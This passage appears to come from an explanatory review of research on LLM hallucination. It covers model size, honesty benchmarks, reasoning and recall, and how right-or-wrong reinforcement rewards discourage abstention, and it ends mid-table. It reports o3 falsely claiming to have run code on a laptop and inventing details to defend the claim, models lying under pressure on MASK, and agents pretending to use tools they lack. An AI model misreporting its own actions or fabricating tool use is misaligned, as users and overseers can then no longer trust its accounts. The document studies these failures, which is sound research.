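The method works less well on closed models. Li's first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in a LessWrong post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and found two serious problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The software also rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which lose more points because they guess more. Accuracy then appeared to rise more slowly with size, so a high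 score implied an enormous model. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they treated as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as a better estimate.

Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and said that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days. The revised version removes 89 questions, drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives size estimates as ranges. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, which is too wide to be of much use.

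The criticism did not overturn another finding, that newer models are not measurably better at recalling obscure facts than older models of the same size. On reasoning tests, small models have been catching up with older large ones, and the "densing law" holds that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to obscure facts, models of a given size would gain about 15 points a year on Li's test. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was about 1.6 points a year (0.13 a month), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several other versions of the analysis on the first dataset, and all of them ruled out the densing law's prediction.

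The confidence interval does extend to an improvement of about 4 points a year, roughly what a model would gain by growing 1.8 times larger. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, which test reasoning, models of equal size improved much faster, by about two points a month. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning without giving them much more knowledge of rare facts.

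### Knowing more without guessing less

Li's accuracy score counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a cautious model can score low even when it knows the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On fifth-tier questions, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the time, while the older model refused 15% of the time. Sonnet 4 may know just as much as the older model, but the test cannot confirm this.

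In Li's separate analysis of questions that models did not answer correctly, size was a poor predictor of how often they hallucinated. On the three hardest tiers, Google's smaller Gemma models had hallucination rates of 89–97%. Although OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77% of all the questions correctly, it and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had rates of 98–99%. The small versions of GPT-5 had rates of 3–4%. These differences follow the developer and the generation of training rather than the number of parameters.

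Questions with no right answer give a cleaner test, because a model cannot improve by learning the answer. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy as stated. Some ask for something a theorem rules out, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others name something plausible that does not exist, such as a JavaScript package called "express-fastrouter". The model should usually point out the problem. Treating the package as real is also a security risk, since an attacker can register the name and wait for developers to install it.

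The researchers tested 17 open models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. The table shows how often each size group hallucinated.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks discuss famous impossibility results, so larger models, which know more, are better at recognizing them. But no document states that "express-fastrouter" was never published, so the model has to notice that it knows nothing about the name, and larger models were only slightly better at this. The models' caution depended on how suspicious the request looked. Across all 17 models, a misspelled package name caused a hallucination 14% of the time, while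 a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package did so 94% of the time.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are the best comparison because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

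Comparisons across the whole set do not isolate the effect of size as well. Dasu and colleagues ran models of up to 32 billion parameters compressed to four bits per weight, and larger ones at full precision. The smallest models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest from 2025 and 2026. Both differences probably exaggerate the benefit of size, so its effect on invented packages is probably even smaller than the small improvement measured. All the models were open, so the results may not apply to the best commercial ones.

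Among the large models, training seems to matter more than size. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest at 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion, hallucinated on half. MiniMax-M3 reasons at length before it answers, but so do some models that did badly. MiniMax-M3 also sometimes used up its output limit without answering.

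Some models flagged a problem and wrote the code anyway. In the three models that hallucinated least, 29% of the remaining hallucinations came with a warning that something might not exist or that the task might be impossible, compared with 4% in the two that hallucinated most. The stronger models' remaining errors were therefore partly a failure to act on problems they had already flagged.

Jung and Gonen (*PhantomBench*, 2026) found an even less regular relationship between model size and hallucination. They recombined parts of real names to create more than 60,000 terms and entities, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike", and kept only those that never appeared in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Any answer that treats the thing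 as real is a hallucination.

In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the share of such answers, averaged across question types, fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. For Llama 3, it rose from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 22% at 70 billion. The larger Llama was better at recognizing that an invented term did not exist when asked directly, but worse on the other seven combinations of question and concept type.

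Part of the small Llama's good result comes from a general reluctance to answer, since it also tended to abstain on common, real concepts. Knowing less may explain some of the rest. OpenAI observed that a model that knows no Māori can easily recognize its limits. A larger model has more related material from which to build a plausible answer. The findings probably extend to real but obscure subjects, because abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.76) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.32).

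These results broadly match what Kalai and colleagues' explanation predicts. Increasing a model's size reduces errors caused by missing knowledge but has no consistent effect on guessing.

### Are larger models more truthful?

The worry that scale makes models less truthful goes back to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022 to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. At first, larger models did worse because they had learned more popular misconceptions. According to the MASK paper by Ren and colleagues, even larger models later reversed this trend, and scores now rise with scale.

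In 2024, Zhou and colleagues renewed the worry in *Nature* with *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Later results support that claim in some settings, such as Llama's answers about invented concepts, and contradict it in others, such as impossible programming tasks. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also reports that, in long answers, one hallucination leads to others faster in larger models.

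The recovery in TruthfulQA scores does not necessarily mean that larger models are more honest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They applied principal component analysis to several dozen models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension captured about 70% of the variation among chat models. They used each model's position on it as a capability score, and compared that score with the model's ranking on each safety benchmark.

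Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For MT-Bench, which grades how well a model's replies match human preferences, the rank correlation was 0.79. For comparison, the researchers note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. MT-Bench also correlated at 0.80 with training compute alone, so a developer could score higher just by training a bigger model.

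The same objection applies to truthfulness tests, but someone who holds the by-product view could welcome the correlation. If a larger model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users read fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. The correlation is a problem only for those who treat the scores as evidence that a model will admit ignorance or resist pressure to lie, because the tests measure neither.

On MASK, which was built to measure honesty, models trained with more compute tended to score lower, which suggests that scale does not improve honesty. None of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The rate of lying varied widely between developers, from 63% for xAI's Grok 2 and 54% for DeepSeek-V3 to 28% for Llama 3.1 405B and 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues infer that honesty depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on the capabilities a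 model acquires in pretraining.

Small models know less, so they may have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict, which could make them look more honest than they are. The negative correlation between scale and honesty is therefore better evidence that scale does not produce honesty than that it makes models dishonest.

Later work shows that a model's honesty can change a great deal while its size stays fixed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes methods that adjust a model's internal activity as it writes, without retraining it. The best method raised the share of honest answers on MASK from 54% to 81% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Lies We Can See* (August 2026) reran MASK's public questions on 12 models that process both images and text. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini both scored high, so a recent model does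 not have to be its developer's largest to resist pressure to lie.

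## Does reasoning before answering help a model recall facts?

Reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts, even for a question like "Who is the author of this book?", which involves nothing to work out. It is less clear why it helps here than with a math problem, where the model can work through intermediate steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, so the knowledge stored in them is also the same. The test used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 built from templates such as "Who is [X] married to?"

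Reasoning improved every model's results on both sets. The researchers also drew up to 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. The advantage of reasoning persisted and often widened as the number of attempts grew, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only made likely answers more likely. Questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit more than the others, although there were few of them.

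### Stored but not retrieved

A likely explanation is that models store facts they cannot readily produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model that fails to answer "Oasis" may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Accuracy scores count both failures the same way, but addressing the first requires a larger model or more training data, while addressing the second requires a better way to use what the model has already stored.

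The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to just before the answer. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, with reasoning switched off so that it could not work out the answer from other facts. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's gradable responses to either task were right.

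The retrieval test left out the passage and used four questions per fact, two in the fact's original direction and two in reverse, with a different wording for each question in a pair. A model was counted as knowing a fact only if it usually got all four right. The table shows the results for four of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
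| Stored, known without reasoning | 61.6 | 72.2 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Stored, known only with reasoning | 21.5 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 8.6 |
| Stored, not known either way | 12.2 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 31.6 |
| Not stored, known with reasoning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Not stored, not known | 4.0 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to retrieve 33.7% of the facts, though it had stored them. Reasoning recovered 64% of these, or 21.5% of all facts. It produced only about a sixth of the 4.8% of facts that GPT-5 had not stored. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model could not otherwise retrieve. For facts not stored, the paper gives 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another, and GPT-5's result fits only the wider range. In the leading models, roughly 10–20% of all facts were available only through reasoning.

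These definitions probably exaggerate retrieval failure, because a model has to pass only one of two tasks to count as storing a fact but all four questions to count as retrieving it. Still, GPT-5 without reasoning missed 17% of the facts it had stored even on questions in the original direction alone. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts, but those facts are relatively prominent. The models may not have stored the more obscure facts in Li's test, where accuracy keeps rising with model size.

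Retrieval failures were most common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could retrieve only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Some errors that look like missing knowledge are therefore retrieval failures.

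Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence by another method in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. The share was 40–50% in all but the three weakest models, regardless of size.

A first token also narrows the possibilities, so anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To account for this, the researchers compared the correct first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had considered about equally likely. The four models tested continued the correct token more confidently 60–67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This modest signal suggests that the models had stored something about many of the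 answers.

### Why writing more text helps

Reasoning helps partly because it gives the model more computation. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so writing more text before the answer allows more processing. Gekhman and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. With its real reasoning, the model scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so the filler accounted for most of the gain in single attempts.

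Part of that gain may come from switching the model into its reasoning mode, in which it may have had more training. But repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, so length matters. On SimpleQA, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Over repeated attempts, filler never fully matched real reasoning, which suggests that the content matters too.

Most of the useful content in the model's reasoning seems to be related facts, which act as cues. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These lists helped more than filler of the same length and recovered most of the gain from reasoning over repeated attempts.

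For example, without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When it was given a list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. When it was given filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

Cues can also mislead the model, because it generates them itself and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning attempts per question. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts whose facts were all correct and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

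Hard questions could cause both false intermediate facts and false answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate of attempts with false facts against the success rate of attempts without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where equal success rates would give a slope of 1. This effect is much smaller than the raw gap suggests. Some of it may also be noise, since estimating rates from as few as ten attempts tends to flatten a fitted line. A false intermediate fact probably makes a false answer more likely, but how much more is uncertain.

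Keeping only attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the template questions. This method has limited practical use because a system with web search could look up the answer instead. The researchers suggest rewarding accurate intermediate facts during training.

### Training recall directly

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve recall in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained to reason. They trained it on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. An exact answer earned one point, a response that contained the right answer earned half a point, and anything else earned nothing. They also deducted a tenth of a point for incorrect formatting.

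| Test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions with several steps) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. The other gains were significant, but they were much smaller on tests that were not a source of training questions. Training the model to imitate its own earlier successful reasoning helped less, and the model then scored 63.8% on TriviaQA.

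Ma and Hewitt argue that the model's earlier reasoning training had not already taught it to reason well for recall because such training concentrates on math and code, where useful reasoning is a series of logical steps. For recall, useful reasoning is anything that brings out the stored fact, logical or not. They point out that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved recall by an average of 0.8 points across four models but lowered math scores for three of them. This suggests that the models were already reasoning nearly as well as they could on math, but not on recall.

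That evidence is weak, because the differences are about one point and GPT-5.2 improved on both. The ten-point gain on TriviaQA is better evidence that the earlier training left room for improvement. It is hard to tell from the text what changed. The reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in its quality. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model just answered "Rudyard Kipling".

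Ordinary reasoning training may still supply some of the benefit. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. On questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 54%. Telling both models to work through the hierarchy of codes reduced the gap to 7.5 points, which suggests that V3 had stored many of the answers it missed. Released models differ in other ways too, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rare facts, then tested it on common facts that it had previously failed to produce. It produced 10% of these after reinforcement learning, compared with 1% after conventional fine-tuning on the same data.

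Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for correct direct answers, then tested them only on facts that had not appeared in training. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46%. After training, the models found about as many correct answers in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, most of the difference between the trained and original models disappeared.

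Training therefore mainly made existing answers more likely rather than adding new ones. The trained models gave the right answer about half the time when it had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts before training, but only 6–13% of the time when it had never appeared. They did not meaningfully improve on SimpleQA, where they started at about 4–5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that correct answers there were too rare to give reinforcement learning much to reward.

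Training improved recall in both experiments, but it gave the models no incentive to abstain, because "I don't know" scored no higher than a wrong answer.

### What more reasoning cannot supply

Reasoning draws only on the question and the model's weights, so it cannot add information that neither contains. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, make this precise for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the weights hold an amount of information *I* about the right one, then however long the model reasons,

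**probability of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (*I* + ln 2)/ln *m***

For a birthday the model has never encountered, *I* is zero and *m* is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This is a loose bound, since a random guess would fail 99.7% of the time. The formula counts abstentions as failures, so it doesn't determine how many failures are wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without search, varying how long they reasoned. For most models, reasoning longer did not consistently improve accuracy, though some reasoning can still be better than none. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed.

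Wrong answers often increased as reasoning grew longer. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. In one case, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, invented details to support that date, and answered incorrectly. The false cues that Gekhman and colleagues studied could build up in the same way.

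With a search tool, longer reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 41% to 53% on a set of questions about hard-to-find information and cut its share of wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning made some models answer more readily and others less. When xAI's Grok 3 mini reasoned for longer, it gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA, but 93% of the errors it avoided became abstentions, not correct answers. Reasoning can therefore only recover facts that a model has stored. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall about 16% of the Wikipedia facts. On such questions, a model that answers less readily abstains more often instead of answering wrongly.

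## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning make models guess more?

Reasoning training helps a model recall facts, but it might also encourage guessing because its usual reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Figures in OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini raised this worry. The card compares these two reasoning models with an earlier one, o1, and reports each model's accuracy and share of wrong answers. The other two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming every response was right, wrong or an abstention.

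| Test | Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Abstention | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1 but twice as many wrong ones. Its abstention rate was 29 percentage points lower, while its share of right answers was 12 points higher and its share of wrong answers 17 points higher. When o1 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 30% of the time and abstained otherwise. If o3 had kept that rate, its share of wrong answers would have fallen to about 12% because it knew more, but the share rose to 33%.

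OpenAI says o3 makes more right claims and more wrong ones because it "tends to make more claims overall". It attributes o4-mini's errors to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. The figures fit both explanations. o4-mini's hallucination rate on PersonQA was slightly lower than o3's, so its extra errors came from knowing fewer answers rather than guessing more readily. On SimpleQA, o3 differed less from o1 because o1 already guessed at most of the questions it could not answer.

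*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) cites OpenAI's card as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. The card cannot support that claim, because all three models in the comparison are reasoning models. It shows that one generation of reasoning models guessed more than the one before. OpenAI did not identify the cause and wrote that more research was needed.

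Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested o3 before its release and found a related fault. The model often described actions it had not taken. According to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for programmers, o3 repeatedly claimed to have used a code tool and made up further details to defend the claim. When asked how it had timed a piece of code, it falsely replied that it had run the code outside ChatGPT on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 gigabytes of memory and copied the numbers.

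Transluce saw similar fabrications in o1 and o3-mini, and suggested two causes. Rewarding only correct outcomes may encourage blind guessing. The models also lose access to their reasoning after each reply, so they can't see how they reached an earlier answer when a user asks about it. Both explanations are hypotheses, because Transluce, as an outside lab, could not retrain o3 to test them.

### How a right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention

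The arithmetic of reasoning training shows how such a reward could encourage guessing. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and a program scores every answer. The method then compares each score with the group's average. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, give the formula:

**advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation**

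A positive advantage makes an answer like that one more likely in future, and a negative advantage makes it less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times. It is right once, wrong five times, and abstains twice. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33.

| Answers | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
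|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| 5 wrong | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 2 abstentions | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |

Training reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the abstentions exactly as much as the errors. The six attempts to answer have an average advantage of +0.13, compared with −0.38 for the abstentions, so training favors answering over abstaining even though five of the six attempts were wrong. If a wrong answer scored −1, the group's average score would be −0.5, and training would reinforce the abstentions because they would score above that average.

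The pressure to answer rather than abstain depends on how often the model is right. If all eight attempts earn nothing, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If seven attempts are right and one is an abstention, the abstention has an advantage of −2.65. Penalizing the abstention is reasonable in this case because the model usually knows the answer. It becomes harmful if the model learns a general habit of answering and applies it to questions it cannot answer.

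Ravikumar argues that reinforcement learning on math problems makes models guess more. The model is rewarded only when its number matches the correct answer, so it learns to always give a number. The choice of questions makes this worse, because every problem in an ordinary math training set has a solution, so abstaining is never the right response.

Kalai and colleagues could link benchmark scoring to training only indirectly, but in reasoning training the scoring rule directly shapes the model. It takes experiments to find out whether the habit of answering extends beyond the training questions.

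### What happens after training on math

In the most direct test, Shi and colleagues trained four open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems, using a reinforcement learning method closely related to GRPO. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on questions with no answer.

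To create some of these questions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable problems, for example by deleting a condition. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. If the problem doesn't say that the numbers start with 1, it has no unique solution. A model that had been through ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

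Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a separate set of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. The other three models abstained on 0–1% of the same set after training. No model abstained on more than 2% of the altered competition problems. The tendency to answer also extended to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. After training, abstention rates on these questions ranged from 1% to 16%.

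The models were already poor at abstaining before the math training, which removed most of the ability they had. Their initial abstention rates, averaged over the three tests, were 20% or less, even with an explicit invitation to say "I don't know".

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, no known answer, or a crucial detail missing. For instance, a model cannot work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, with the same-sized chat models they were built on. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained, and they also did worse on math and science questions, where reasoning models usually excel.

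The 24% figure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, though. It comes from two pairs of models, and the larger reasoning model was trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, not through reinforcement learning of its own. The abstention labels also came from a small language model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues found better evidence in Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. In most scenarios, abstention improved over the first two stages, which trained the models to follow instructions and then to match people's preferences. It declined in the last stage, in which reinforcement learning rewarded correct math answers and compliance with checkable instructions. The results were consistent at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. However, abstention on questions with missing details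 had already fallen sharply in the first stage, before reinforcement learning began.

### Inventing tools

A similar habit appears in agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines and calculators. Yin and colleagues built a test around 296 tools. In one version, the user asks the model to use a tool it does not have. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both versions, the model should say that it lacks the right tool. One model instead pretended to look up a restaurant and gave its address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

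The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school math problems. Even though the problems involved no tools, the model failed both versions of the tool test more often as its math improved.

They also compared released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. The table shows how often each pair failed, with the non-reasoning version first.

| Models | Parameters | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
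|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 3% → 29% | 24% → 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 4% → 6% | 23% → 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 11% → 18% | 34% → 43% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1% → 4% | 16% → 21% |

The reasoning version did worse in every pair, so size did not remove the effect. But in the no-tool version, the increase was only two to seven percentage points for the three largest pairs, compared with 26 for the smallest. Released models can differ in ways other than reasoning, so these pairs are less informative than a controlled experiment.

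To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after math training, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer on math questions but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool questions. They interpret this drop as unintended damage to the parts of the model that handle tools.

Another of their results casts doubt on that interpretation. When they trained the model on tool use instead, its activity changed by about the same amount on math questions as on tool questions. If math training damages whatever it does not cover, tool training should have changed the model's activity more on math questions. The internal changes occur alongside the extra failures, but do not yet explain them.

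### Is reasoning or the reward to blame?

Yin and colleagues tried to separate the two by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on tool tasks twice, with the same data and reward. In one run, the model had to reason before using a tool, and in the other it used tools directly.

| Model | Fails with no tool | Fails with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 55% | 0.22 |
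| Trained without reasoning | 41% | 64% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90% | 100% | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the reasoning step is more closely associated with the failures than reinforcement learning in general. The gap in failures is large, but the run with reasoning also learned far more of the training task, with its score rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other run. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so the reward favored using tools and gave the model no practice in declining. The model that reasoned may have failed more often because it had learned to favor tools more thoroughly. The researchers would have had to compare the two runs at equal scores to separate the effect of reasoning from the amount of learning.

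A second comparison avoids this problem by using Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the failure rate with an irrelevant tool from 36% to 57% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 47% to 51% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Failures with no tool rose by one and four percentage points, respectively. Reasoning while answering can therefore do some harm, though how much varies widely.

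Other experiments keep the reasoning but change what earns a reward. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their math problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model declined to answer after ordinary training and after training with this mix.

| Model | Altered competition problems | Word problems | Factual questions |
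|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The three larger models abstained much more often after the training, but the smallest did not abstain often until 30% of the problems in its training mixture were unanswerable. Most losses of accuracy on solvable math were five percentage points or less, although they reached ten points on a set of 40 competition problems.

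The results on factual questions are harder to interpret because the researchers tested only factual questions that have no answer, so a model could have reached 99% by refusing factual questions in general. On math, they tested both answerable and unanswerable questions, and the models clearly learned to tell them apart. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) likewise improved abstention in a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that credits abstaining.

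Long reasoning may itself make models guess more, because it gives them more opportunity to produce reasons for an answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of altered math problems and fell on another. They got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

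Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tried to fix this by rewarding models for stopping sooner. They found that models typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Their reward therefore penalizes whatever comes after that point:

**reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × *c* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n***

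Here *c* is 1 if the final response is right and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences of reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model answering an unanswerable question first mentions the missing information in sentence 5, then stops there and abstains, it scores 1. If it writes 15 more sentences before abstaining, it scores 0.625.

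They trained three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion, and compared this reward with two simpler ones. One gave credit only for correct responses, and the other did the same but deducted points for length. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on those counted as correct under all three rewards.

| Reward | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
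|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 tokens | – |
| Right response only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points |
| Right response, minus a charge for length | 243 tokens | −9 points |
| Right response, minus a charge for reasoning past the gap | 591 tokens | −3 points |

All three rewards gave credit for abstaining, and all three made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. The simplest did so while leaving the reasoning almost as long as before, so shorter reasoning cannot explain the improvement. Tsvilodub and colleagues, however, present their results as a benefit of efficient reasoning, and their reward did save more than half the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

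*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem has no solution but do not abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly observed that models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. If the reasoning has already identified that a question is unanswerable, the error lies in the model's decision to answer anyway, and a right-or-wrong reward distorts that decision.

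A pair of small OpenAI models shows that reasoning training and frequent abstention can coexist. OpenAI compared o4-mini with the later GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Abstention | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
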